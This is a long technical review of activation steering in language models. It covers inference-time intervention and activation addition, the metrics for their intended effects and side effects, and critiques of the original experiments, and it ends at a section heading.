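# Inference-time intervention and activation addition: on-target effects, off-target damage and how both are measured

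## What activation editing is and what counts as an off-target effect

Activation editing, or activation steering, changes what a language model does while it runs, without retraining it. Before it produces a word, a language model computes a series of intermediate vectors called activations. Steering adds a vector to some of these activations and leaves the model's weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged. Later work followed two methods from 2023. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) added vectors at a few chosen points inside a model's layers to make its answers more truthful. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which adds a vector to the running total that all layers share.

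Both methods take little compute. Activation addition can work from a single pair of short prompts, and a user can adjust its strength. But an edit seldom changes only what its designer intended. A vector that pushes a model towards truthful answers might also make it vaguer, less fluent or worse at arithmetic. The practical value of steering depends on how large these side effects are for a given amount of intended change.

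### How a transformer produces a word

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Most current models use an architecture called the transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out its arithmetic in full.

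The model first looks up a vector for each token. In Llama 2 7B Chat, one of four models that Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered, this vector holds 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back:

new vector = old vector + outputs of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

The feed-forward block works on each token position separately, while attention heads move information between positions. For example, in "Anna dropped the cup because she", a head can carry information about Anna to the position of "she". Each layer of Llama 2 7B Chat has 32 heads running in parallel, each working with vectors of 128 numbers.

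Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector the "residual stream" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own. Whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

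A steering vector added at layer 12 becomes part of the input to every later layer, so it can also affect components that don't deal with the intended property. Token probabilities must add up to one, so an edit that makes some tokens more likely also makes others less likely.

### From a property to a direction

Steering rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) describes as the idea that many interpretable concepts correspond to directions in the residual stream. If truthfulness corresponds to a direction, then moving an activation in that direction should make the output more truthful. To find the direction, researchers run the model on examples that have the property and examples that lack it, and record the activations at some location in the model.

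A linear probe is a small classifier trained on those activations. It predicts the property with the formula

p = σ(θ · x + b)

where x is the activation, θ a vector of learned weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector θ is the direction in which the probe's prediction rises fastest, so it can serve as a steering vector. A difference of means needs no training at all: average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative ones, and subtract.

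The two recipes can give different directions. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, with truthful examples at (4, 3) and (6, 1) and false ones at (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 2), so the difference of means is (3, 0). But the coordinates add up to 7 in every truthful example and 4 in every false one, so a probe fitted closely to these points gives the direction (1, 1), which separates the groups more cleanly. Finding either direction doesn't prove that adding it will change the model's answers. A probe shows that the activations carry information about truth, but whether the model uses that direction has to be tested by experiment.

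The subtraction in the difference of means removes a large offset that activations tend to share and that is unrelated to any particular property. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-2 XL's activations on fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories and checked which tokens each average pointed towards. Without subtraction, all three gave the same list, headed by "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the model's overall average, the fantasy vector pointed to "enchanted" and "mystical".

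The edit itself is one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v the steering vector and α the steering strength. With h = (2, 5), v = (3, 0) and α = 0.5, the new activation is (3.5, 5). Setting α to zero leaves the model unchanged, and a negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction. The experimenter also chooses the layer or heads, and the token positions. Values of α are hard to compare across layers and models because activations are much larger in some than in others. Raj therefore reports the length of the added vector as a share of the stream's typical length. An added vector of length 6 is 10% of a stream of length 60, but 60% of one of length 10.

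### On-target and off-target effects

The on-target effect of an edit is the change in the property it was supposed to change. An off-target effect is any other change it causes. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, use "self-effect" and "cross-effect" in much the same way. Selectivity is the degree to which an edit changes only its target. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call it specificity.

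Not all off-target effects are harmful, and "off-target damage" refers only to those that are. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that some weak edits improved measures they were not meant to change.

Which effects count as off-target depends on how researchers define the target. Goyal and Daumé consider a model that refuses too many harmless questions, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. If the target is "refuses less", a steered model that also explains how to build a bomb is a complete success, but if the target is "answers harmless questions that sound harmful", the same model has suffered serious off-target damage. Testing only unrelated abilities such as arithmetic can miss the damage most likely to matter, so they also test the neighbouring behaviour of refusing harmful requests, and then that behaviour under prompts written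 to defeat it.

### Four yardsticks

The broadest measure is KL divergence, which compares the next-token probabilities of the unsteered model, p, with those of the steered model, q:

KL = Σ p(t) · ln( p(t) / q(t) )

The sum runs over all tokens t. Suppose the unsteered model gives "the" a probability of 0.7, "a" 0.2 and "my" 0.1, and the steered model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The KL divergence is then 0.236 − 0.081 − 0.069, or about 0.085. Identical distributions would give zero. On prompts that concern the target, this figure includes the intended change, so *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) averages it over neutral prompts instead. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) splits a single prediction into on-target and off-target parts. KL divergence can detect changes that no one thought to test for, but it does not distinguish a harmless change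 of wording from a lost ability.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If a model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. If the steered model gives them 0.25, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, its perplexity is about 5.7. Researchers use perplexity in two ways that are easy to confuse. Turner and colleagues measure how well the steered model predicts ordinary human text, and report the ratio of steered to unsteered perplexity, which is about 1.4 in this example. Others have the steered model write text and compute that text's perplexity under a separate model, to test its fluency.

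Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions a model gets right. On 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, a model might get 900 right before steering and 870 after, a loss of two percentage points. Losses this small are hard to measure precisely. If steering made 75 right answers wrong and 45 wrong answers right, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −3.4 to −0.6 points. Raj judges an edit by the lower end of the interval, so this one would fail a three-point limit despite a measured loss of only two. That rule is sensible for anyone who wants assurance that an edit is safe, rather than just a failure to detect harm.

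Some properties have no answer key, so researchers ask a second language model to judge them. In Yang and colleagues' scheme, the judge scores fluency as 0, 1 or 2. If ten unsteered answers all score 2, and after steering seven score 2, two score 1 and one scores 0, the average has dropped from 2.0 to 1.6. The judge also scores how clearly an answer expresses the target concept and how well it addresses the question. A common summary is the harmonic mean of the three scores, but it mixes on-target and off-target effects, so researchers can't recover the side effects from it. For example, an answer that fully expresses the concept but only loosely addresses the question (2, 1, 2) gets 1.5, the same as an answer that half expresses the concept but addresses the question well (1, 2, 2).

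Judge models also need checking against people. Ong and colleagues found that a second judge model ranked answers almost the same way as their first (correlation 0.93), but two models can miss the same errors. Luo and colleagues compared their automatic judge with three human raters, and the judge failed their calibration test.

### Why one operating point says little

An operating point is one fixed choice of vector, location and strength. Suppose a paper reports only that, at one operating point, steering raised a model's truthfulness score by 30 points and lowered its MMLU score by 2. The reader cannot tell whether half the strength would have brought most of the gain with almost no loss on MMLU. Comparing two methods on such figures is even less reliable, as these invented numbers show.

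| Method | Strength | On-target gain (points) | KL divergence on neutral prompts | Benchmark accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 0.020 | 0.3 |
| A | 2 | 20 | 0.080 | 1.2 |
| A | 3 | 30 | 0.180 | 2.5 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 0.045 | 0.7 |
| B | 2 | 27 | 0.180 | 2.8 |
| B | 3 | 30 | 0.405 | 6.0 |

If one paper tests method A at strength 1, another tests method B at strength 3, and B looks three times as effective and twenty times as disruptive, these results don't show which method is better. Comparing both at strength 1 doesn't help, because a strength of 1 means something different for each method.

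The curves for A and B cross, so which one is more selective depends on how much steering the user wants. For an on-target gain of 20 points, B causes less off-target change than A (a KL divergence of 0.045 against 0.080), but for a gain of 30 points, A causes less (0.180 against 0.405). At an equal KL divergence of 0.180, A yields 30 points and B yields 27. The better choice also changes with the accuracy limit. A user who will accept a loss of one point gets 10 points from A and 20 from B, while a user who will accept a loss of three gets 30 from A and 27 from B.

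Recent papers use each of these designs. Park and colleagues compare methods at the same probability of the target concept. Luo and colleagues adjust the strength of every vector until its KL divergence on neutral prompts is between 0.09 and 0.11 before looking at behaviour. Raj sets accuracy limits of one, three and five points and picks the strength with the largest gain within each limit. Yang and colleagues plot whole curves.

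Experimenters often compare a steering vector with a random vector of the same length, but this doesn't ensure a fair comparison either. Luo and colleagues explain that, for small edits, KL divergence grows with the square of the strength, at a rate that depends on the direction. A model's output may therefore hardly change when the edit points one way and change sharply when an equally long edit points another way.

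A KL match holds only for the prompts, text length and model used. To draw a curve of overall side effects, researchers must decide how to weight measures such as fluency and mathematics against each other; Yang and colleagues weight eleven measures equally and then test other weightings. Choosing the best-scoring strength and reporting its score on the same questions tends to overstate its performance, because part of that score is luck. Raj avoids this by fixing the strength before testing it on new questions.

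### Forerunners

The trade-off is older than either 2023 method. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) used a word list or a small classifier to shift GPT-2's activations towards a topic or sentiment at every token, with a penalty on KL divergence to protect fluency. The share of passages on the chosen topic rose from 11.1% to 46.9%, while perplexity rose only from 39.85 to 43.62. When they steered sentiment, human ratings of fluency fell from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5, but perplexity hardly changed (42.1 before, 41.8 after), so perplexity alone would not have shown the damage.

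Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, searched for a vector for each sentence that would make GPT-2 reproduce that sentence almost perfectly. They then subtracted the average vector of negative restaurant reviews from that of positive ones, added the difference at ten strengths, and plotted how often the sentiment flipped against how much of the original wording remained. At high strengths the model began to repeat itself, as in "bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter". Both earlier methods needed a new optimisation for every token or every sentence, whereas inference-time intervention and activation addition compute a vector once and reuse it on any prompt.

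## Inference-time intervention: the original experiments on attention heads

Inference-time intervention (ITI) starts from a gap between the information in a model's activations and the answers it writes. Li and colleagues studied LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in early 2023. A probe on a single attention head could tell true answers from false ones with up to 83.3% accuracy, while fewer than a third of the model's own answers were true. They reported a gap of 40 percentage points between probing and answering. This comparison favours the probe, because guessing would get half of the true-or-false labels right, while written answers have no such baseline. The gap still gave them reason to test whether pushing the activations towards "true" would make the model's answers more truthful.

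The models in that experiment are now far out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. But researchers were still using the method as a baseline in October 2026.

### Choosing the heads and the direction

Li and colleagues took their definition of truth from one benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It has 817 questions, such as what happens if you walk under a ladder, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Each question has an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false reference answers. Pairing every question with each of its answers gave 5,918 pairs, each labeled true or false.

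LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads. Li and colleagues ran the model on every pair and recorded the output of each head at the last token. They trained one linear probe per head on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Many heads did no better than chance. The 18th head of the 14th layer did best, with the 83.3% accuracy mentioned above. They ranked the heads by accuracy and kept the top K.

Li and colleagues used the probes to choose the heads, but took the steering vector for each head from the difference between its mean outputs on true and false answers, which they call the "mass mean shift". Scaled to length 1, this difference is the head's truthful direction, θ. They also measured σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, so that one strength setting could work for heads whose outputs vary by very different amounts.

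Inference-time intervention needs little data. The original experiments used 81 questions to choose K = 48 heads and a strength of α = 15, half to find the directions and half to compare settings. Truthfulness soon stopped improving with more questions.

### The edit is a constant

Leaving out the feed-forward block, a layer with ITI computes

x′ = x + Σ Qₕ(aₕ + ασₕθₕ)

where x is the residual stream entering the layer, aₕ the output of head h, and Qₕ the matrix that converts the head's 128 numbers into the 4,096 of the stream. The sum runs over all heads in the layer, and θₕ is zero for heads outside the top K. The model repeats the computation for every token it generates.

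Since Qₕ only multiplies and adds, the sum splits in two:

x′ = x + ΣQₕaₕ + αΣQₕσₕθₕ

The first two terms are the layer's ordinary computation. The last does not depend on the input, so the edit adds one fixed vector per layer, however many heads it involves. Li and colleagues point out that a developer can store this vector as the layer's bias, a constant that many architectures already add, and they released a Llama 2 model edited in this way. The edit therefore adds almost no computing time. It also adds the same vector for every prompt, whether the prompt is a question about ladders or a request for a poem.

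This example uses invented numbers and a head with two coordinates instead of 128. The head's average output is (1.0, 0.5) on true answers and (0.4, −0.3) on false ones. The difference, (0.6, 0.8), already has length 1, so it is θ. If σ is 0.7 and α is 15, the shift is 15 × 0.7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.3, 8.4), and an output of (0.5, 0.1) becomes (6.8, 8.5). Suppose Q turns a head output (a, b) into the stream vector (0.1a, 0.1b, 0.1a + 0.1b). The head then adds (0.05, 0.01, 0.06) to the stream without the edit and (0.68, 0.85, 1.53) with it. The difference is (0.63, 0.84, 1.47), and it would be the same for any other head output.

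The shift in this example is 10.5 units long, but the true and false averages are only 1 unit apart, so the edit moves an activation far past both clusters. The numbers here are invented, but real ones would also give a large overshoot. σ is measured across true and false answers together, so the two averages can't be more than about 2σ apart, and a shift of 15σ is always at least seven times the gap. At the chosen strength, ITI therefore pushes the selected heads' activations well outside their normal range.

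### The 2023 scores

Li and colleagues scored written answers with two fine-tuned GPT-3 models, one judging whether an answer was true and the other whether it was informative. Their main metric, true*informative, is the product of the two average scores. To measure side effects, they computed KL divergence from the unedited model and cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) on a sample of ordinary web text. They tested LLaMA-7B and two versions of it that other groups had trained to follow instructions, Alpaca and Vicuna.

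| Model | True*informative (%) | True (%) | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 43.5 | 31.6 → 49.1 | 2.16 → 2.48 | 0.40 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.7 → 66.6 | 2.56 → 2.92 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 88.6 | 2.63 → 3.36 | 1.41 |

The LLaMA-7B row uses 5% of the questions to find the directions. The other two rows use half the questions to find the directions and the other half to test them, and then swap the halves.

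The on-target gains are large, and the doubling on Alpaca made the method well known. Li and colleagues describe the off-target damage as relatively low, but that is hard to accept for Vicuna. If the cross-entropy uses natural logarithms, as is usual, an increase of 0.73 means that perplexity on ordinary text doubled, from about 14 to 29. For LLaMA-7B and Alpaca it rose by roughly 40%. By comparison, the *SteerCheck* comparison described earlier held its vectors to a KL divergence of about 0.10, though on different text. The damage that came with a given gain also varied a lot between the three models, although they share the same architecture. Alpaca gained 33 points, while Vicuna gained 23 with more than twice Alpaca's KL divergence.

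The intervention also made answers less informative, which accounts for part of the gain in truthfulness. Dividing the true*informative score by the true score gives the implied share of informative answers. It fell from about 97% to 89% on LLaMA-7B and from 93% to 84% on Vicuna, but barely changed on Alpaca (99% to 98%).

The sweep over strengths shows the same thing. As α and K increase, true*informative rises to a peak and then falls. Truthfulness keeps improving past the peak, but the model answers more and more questions with "I have no comment". This is partly due to the prompt, which followed the benchmark's standard practice and told the model to give exactly that reply unless it was completely certain. A stronger edit may be making the model more cautious, more obedient to that instruction, or both. These scores don't show how the same edit would affect a user who had written no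 such instruction. Li and colleagues offer no best value of α. They advise users to set it by trial and error, according to how much they mind false answers and unhelpful ones.

The published list of answers before and after the edit is more informative than the averages. On 22 questions about superstitions, eight answers changed from false to true and none changed from true to false. When asked which blood type makes the best CEOs, the model chose type O before the edit and denied any correlation after it. On 17 questions about weather, five answers became true, one became false and ten stayed false. For example, the model said before the edit that it rains endlessly in the rain forest, and after the edit that it rains endlessly in the desert.

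Some of the edited model's successes are odd. When asked which cities get more rain than Seattle, the unedited model named New York and Miami. The edited model only gave Seattle's annual rainfall, and the judge scored this as a change from false to true. Another edited answer said that people born in the Year of the Snake "have a personality that is", and stopped there. The judge scored the answers to that question as true both before and after the edit. Truthfulness scoring gives no grounds for penalising a broken sentence, so this kind of damage could only show up in the informativeness score or in the figures on web text.

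On the multiple-choice version of the benchmark, where a model is correct if it gives the true answer the highest probability, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%. Alpaca and Vicuna gained four to six percentage points. The edit changed what the models wrote much more than how they ranked supplied answers.

Li and colleagues also applied the same vectors and settings, without further tuning, to three other sets of questions. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, from 89.6% to 91.1% on the trivia set TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. For the first two, GPT-4 wrote a plausible false answer to each question, and the model was correct if it gave the true answer a higher probability. Random guessing would score 50% on this test, so the edited model is only just above chance on Natural Questions.

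These results are good evidence that ITI raises the TruthfulQA score without seriously damaging factual knowledge. But all three tests ask for correct answers to factual or academic questions, so they mostly measure how far the intended effect spreads. Li and colleagues thought the gain on MMLU probably came partly from its questions and answers resembling TruthfulQA's. They did not test long answers, multi-step arithmetic, fiction or refusals. They also did not test the behaviours closest to truthfulness, such as how confidently a model states things it knows or whether it corrects a user's mistake.

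### Does choosing heads make the edit less invasive?

Li and colleagues call ITI "minimally invasive" because, they argued, it changes only the heads most related to truth and leaves irrelevant ones alone. Earlier methods edited the residual stream. To test their approach, they compared editing the top heads with editing all 1,024 heads and with editing the same number of individual coordinates, picked one by one from a single large probe. They also compared four directions in the top heads. Every row below is for LLaMA-7B at the strength that worked best for that row.

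| What was edited | Direction | α | True*informative (%) | True (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 30.5 | 31.6 | 0 |
| Top heads | Difference of means | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 0.27 |
| All heads | Difference of means | 5 | 35.4 | 37.1 | 0.08 |
| Single coordinates | Difference of means | 15 | 39.2 | 55.3 | 1.95 |
| Top heads | Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 0.06 |
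| Top heads | Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 0.06 |
| Top heads | Random | 20 | 31.2 | 32.3 | 0.02 |

Editing the top heads clearly beat editing single coordinates, with a higher score at a seventh of the KL divergence. Compared with editing all heads, it gave a better score (42.3 against 35.4) but more than three times the KL divergence (0.27 against 0.08). The table therefore shows that editing selected heads can reach a higher peak score, but not that it is less invasive than editing all heads. That would require comparing the two edits at the same KL divergence or the same score, which the table doesn't do.

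KL divergence grows with the square of the strength for small edits, so α would have to fall from 20 to about 11 to lower the top heads' KL divergence from 0.27 to 0.08. If the gain shrank in proportion, the score would be about 37, against 35.4 for editing everything. The gain may not be proportional to α, so this rough estimate could be off by a few points in either direction. But it suggests that most of the seven-point lead came from a stronger edit rather than a cleaner one.

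Such a small difference is also within the variation between runs. Li and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.0495 for ITI's true*informative score over five runs with different random seeds. The column is labelled as a percentage, but 0.05 of a percentage point is less than half of one question in 817, so the number must be a fraction, which makes it about five percentage points. They call the results "quite stable", but five points is more than the gap between the top heads and single coordinates, and nearly as much as the gap between the top heads and all heads.

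Comparing the directions raises the same problem. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) finds a direction without labels by requiring consistent answers to a statement and its opposite. CCS and the probe weights both have a KL divergence of 0.06, so their scores can be compared directly, and the probe's is 1.4 points higher. The difference of means scores 7.5 points higher than the probe, but at more than four times the KL divergence. Scaled down to 0.06 on the same assumptions, it would score about 36, compared with the probe's 34.8. Its main advantage is that it allows a much stronger intervention before the answers degrade severely, which is useful for getting the highest score but isn't evidence of selectivity.

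Shifting activations in the random direction had almost no effect, even at 20 standard deviations. Li and colleagues based their intuition for ITI on this robustness. They reasoned that a model can absorb a disturbance in a few heads, and that only a coordinated shift in many heads changes high-level behaviour. In the same appendix, they concede that moving an activation in any direction will distort other information stored there, so an edit cannot change only the intended information. ITI's formula also implies wider effects, because the shifts enter the residual stream and so reach later heads that ITI did not modify.

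*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) repeated ITI on Alpaca and compared the 16 heads with the highest probe accuracy to 16 sets of 16 heads picked at random. With ITI's own vectors, the selected heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect. Wang and Veitch also plotted multiple-choice accuracy against KL divergence, and the selected heads gained more accuracy for a given divergence. This is better support for choosing heads than anything in the 2023 ablation, though it compares the selected heads only with random ones, not with intervening on all heads.

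They then tested whether truthfulness is localized in those heads. ITI computes its vectors from averages, which may produce poor vectors for heads that probe badly. So they trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using an objective that raises the probability of true answers relative to false ones. The trained edits beat ITI by a wide margin. Editing random heads worked about as well as editing heads chosen by probing, and both came close to fine-tuning the output weights of every head. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had probed well.

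These trained edits are more flexible than ITI because their strength varies with the input, so they don't show that a constant shift would work equally well anywhere. But they do undercut the idea that the model's truthfulness depends on only a few heads. High probe accuracy identifies heads where a crude vector works, but it doesn't show that those heads can be edited without affecting anything else.

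### TruthfulQA as a measure of truth

Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA to train the probes, compute the vectors, tune K and α, and measure the final score. They kept test questions out of the probes and the vectors, but the 81 questions they used to choose K and α were also scored in the tests on swapped halves, which together cover the whole benchmark. Any split of the questions would also share the benchmark's idea of truth, which is avoiding popular misconceptions. Li and colleagues stress that this is only part of what truth means. *TruthfulQA* similarly warns that a high score doesn't imply that a model will be truthful in a specialised domain.

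*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that it is possible in theory to reach 79.6% accuracy on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, by using two tricks. (TurnTrout is the pen name of Alexander Turner, first author of the activation addition paper.) The first trick is to rule out any answer that implies another answer on the list, since only one can be correct. The second is to pick the odd one out. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that has two options per question. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, they reported that models score much the same on both versions and concluded that past results are probably valid. ITI's headline numbers come from written answers, so these tricks don't affect them.

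Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) later reported a finding that bears on ITI. In *Judging by the Cover*, they tested the new version with a simple classifier that used only six surface features of each answer, such as its length, hedging and number of negations, and not the question. The classifier separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy, which fell to 62.5% without the negation count. They interpret this cautiously, because correcting a misconception often means denying it.

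This could be a bigger problem for a steering vector than for a benchmark score, because a difference of means picks up everything that distinguishes the two groups of answers on average. If true answers contain more negations, ITI's "truthful" direction will partly be a direction for denying things, and denials tend to score well on TruthfulQA. The corrected answers about blood types and sleeping with your head to the north fit this explanation, but they fit real truthfulness equally well, because the denials are correct in those cases. Namjoo and colleagues released a cleaned subset of 476 question pairs in which the six features barely separate the answers. Recomputing ITI's vectors on that subset would be an easy way to test how much of the effect remains.

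The labels contain errors. *HalluLens* (2025), a survey and benchmark of false statements by language models, notes wrong and outdated reference answers. In the discussion under *Gaming TruthfulQA*, one of TruthfulQA's creators accepted that there are mistakes but disputed that there are many. *Safetywashing* (2024) questions whether truthfulness benchmarks merely track general capability. That matters less for ITI than for ranking different models, because ITI is tested by comparing a model with itself and can't add knowledge to the weights.

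True*informative scores from 2023 and 2026 can't be compared, even for the same model, because the judges have changed. Li and colleagues checked their GPT-3 judges against human ratings and found that they slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness, with no sign of bias towards either model. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3 by the time of *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025), and later papers had to use other judges. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026), for example, uses GPT-5.1 to rate each answer from 0 to 1.

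### Head-level intervention on newer models

Most of the later evidence comes from papers that propose a rival method and run ITI as a baseline. Their authors have little reason to tune ITI well and usually report one operating point, so these results call for caution, particularly where ITI does badly.

Luo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, tested it on TruthfulQA, on the logic test LogiQA and on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

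Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested one of the neighbouring behaviours missing from the 2023 experiments: whether a model corrects a false claim buried in a routine request, such as a summary of Einstein's Nobel speech on relativity. (His prize was for something else.)

| Source | Model | Truthfulness measure (%) | Other abilities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo, Quan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | TruthfulQA 19.0 → 19.9 | GSM8K 27.2 → 28.1; LogiQA 28.4 → 28.2 |
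| Luo, Quan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | TruthfulQA 45.1 → 46.0 | GSM8K 83.1 → 66.7; LogiQA 38.5 → 37.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | False claims corrected 39.6 → 20.1 | MMLU-Pro 21.4 → 10.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | False claims corrected 0 → 12.7 | MMLU-Pro 77.6 → 79.8 |

On Llama 3 8B, ITI gained about seven questions out of 817 on TruthfulQA and lost 164 out of 1,000 on GSM8K. If this result is typical of the model, ITI is useless on it. But because only one strength was tested, the result doesn't show whether a weaker intervention would have preserved performance on GSM8K, or whether it would have affected truthfulness at all.

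The result on Llama 3.1 8B is worse, because the edit halved the behaviour that a user would most expect a "truthfulness" vector to improve. Chen and colleagues also found that the share of repeated four-word sequences rose from 0.04 to 0.19, and that accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, fell to about the level of guessing. These results suggest that the edit was so strong that the model was failing generally, not that truthfulness specifically conflicts with correcting people.

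ITI raised Qwen3.5-9B's correction rate from zero to 12.7% without damaging the model. The rate started at zero because Chen and colleagues chose 134 requests on which this model had failed to correct the claim. In a separate test of their own method, adding a random vector raised the rate to 10%. ITI's rate is only slightly higher, so most of its gain may come simply from disturbing the model.

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, went beyond truthfulness and applied ITI to five kinds of task on Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, finding new heads and vectors for each. The results were mostly close to those of the unsteered model. One task was to steer the model into following a formatting rule, such as writing in lowercase, without telling it the rule. On Qwen3-8B, ITI succeeded 3.2% of the time, the same as no steering, while adding a difference of means to the residual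 stream succeeded 38% of the time. When the aim was shorter reasoning, ITI made it slightly longer on two of the three models. ITI did better on Gemma's decisions about when to use a tool, which improved from 38.7% to 44.8%.

The formatting failure came from how the heads were chosen. Cai and colleagues compared prompts that contained the rule with prompts that didn't, and almost any part of the model can detect that difference. Depending on the rule, between 643 and 745 of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads classified all 40 validation examples correctly. ITI had to choose 48 of them, so the choice depended on how the program broke ties. For the rule that every answer must end with a fixed sentence, 650 heads had perfect probes, and the edit never produced the sentence. In 2023 the best probe had reached 83.3%, so the heads could still be ranked. When the probing task is too easy, ITI can't use probe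 accuracy to choose among the top heads.

The other fixed part of the recipe, the constant shift, has also been questioned. In *Multi-Adapter Representation Interventions via Energy Calibration*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at TruthfulQA questions that a model got wrong. For each question, they subtracted the activation on the wrong answer the model preferred from the activation on the right answer. These differences varied widely in length and direction, and many pointed against the average, which suggests that no single vector could correct every mistake. Some of that variation must come from wording, since two answers to a question differ in more than their truth. Even so, a vector that is right on average will push many activations the wrong way, and ITI also applies it to questions the model already answered correctly.

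## Activation addition: the original experiments and their reported side effects

Activation addition, or ActAdd, needs much less preparation than ITI: it takes two short prompts rather than labelled questions and a probe for every head. To make a model write about weddings, a user can run it once on the word "weddings" and once on a blank space, then add the difference in activations to the model's activations on any other prompt. Turner and colleagues found most of their example pairs within minutes.

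Turner et al. concluded that ActAdd controls topic and sentiment while preserving performance on off-target tasks. This rests mainly on one steering vector for the topic of weddings, used at low strength in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. When they steered newer models to reduce toxicity or change sentiment, their own tables show losses of fluency and relevance, sometimes large.

### From two prompts to an edit

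The method has five steps:

1. Choose a positive prompt that has the property and a negative prompt that lacks it, such as "Love" and "Hate". Pad the shorter one with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream just before layer l.
3. Subtract the negative activations from the positive ones, position by position.
4. Multiply the difference by the steering strength, c.
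5. Run the model on the user's prompt up to layer l, add the scaled difference to the first few positions, and let the model continue.

At each of those positions, the new activation is

h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

The residual stream in GPT-2 XL holds 1,600 numbers per position, but this simplified example of the edit uses only one. The user's prompt is "I love dogs", the positive prompt is "weddings" and the negative prompt is a single space. Suppose that just before layer 6, the positive prompt gives −10 at the marker that opens every text and 36 at "weddings", while the negative prompt gives −10 at the marker and 6 at the space. Subtracting the negative prompt's values from the positive prompt's gives 0 at the first position and 30 at the second.

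| | Opening marker | I | love | dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | −10 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| Difference added at c = 1 | 0 | 30 | – | – |
| Steered, c = 1 | −10 | 50 | 35 | 5 |
| Steered, c = 4 | −10 | 140 | 35 | 5 |

The opening marker is the same in both prompts, so its activations cancel and the edit directly changes only the activations at "I". Attention heads in later layers can then carry the wedding information from that position to "love", "dogs" and every word the model writes afterwards.

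ITI shifts the outputs of selected heads at every token the model generates, whereas ActAdd changes the residual stream before a single layer and, in all of the main experiments, only at the start of the prompt. The user has to choose the prompts used to compute the steering vector, the layer and the strength, usually trying layers 6 to 24 and strengths 3 to 20.

The edit makes a large change to a small part of the prompt. At layer 20, the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector works at a strength of 10, which makes it nearly ten times as long as the residual stream vector it is added to. Turner and colleagues estimate that the steering vector then supplies about 90% of the activation at that position. In effect, the edit overwrites a word near the start of the prompt and leaves the rest alone, which may be why the model can still write fluently. Editing later positions steered the model more strongly,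 but editing the very last position reliably broke its syntax.

Not every vector worked. "Love" minus a space, at a strength of 3, left the continuation of "I hate you because" as hostile as before, though "Love" minus "Hate" had made it affectionate. At a strength of 100, a wedding vector produced "I don't know what i n the being of it". Three vectors that worked on GPT-2 XL, including the one for anger, failed on Llama 1 13B. Each published success was the best of three attempts. Other steering methods have also transferred unreliably between models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three of these methods on up to 36 models and found no improvement on many of the models.

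### The wedding tests

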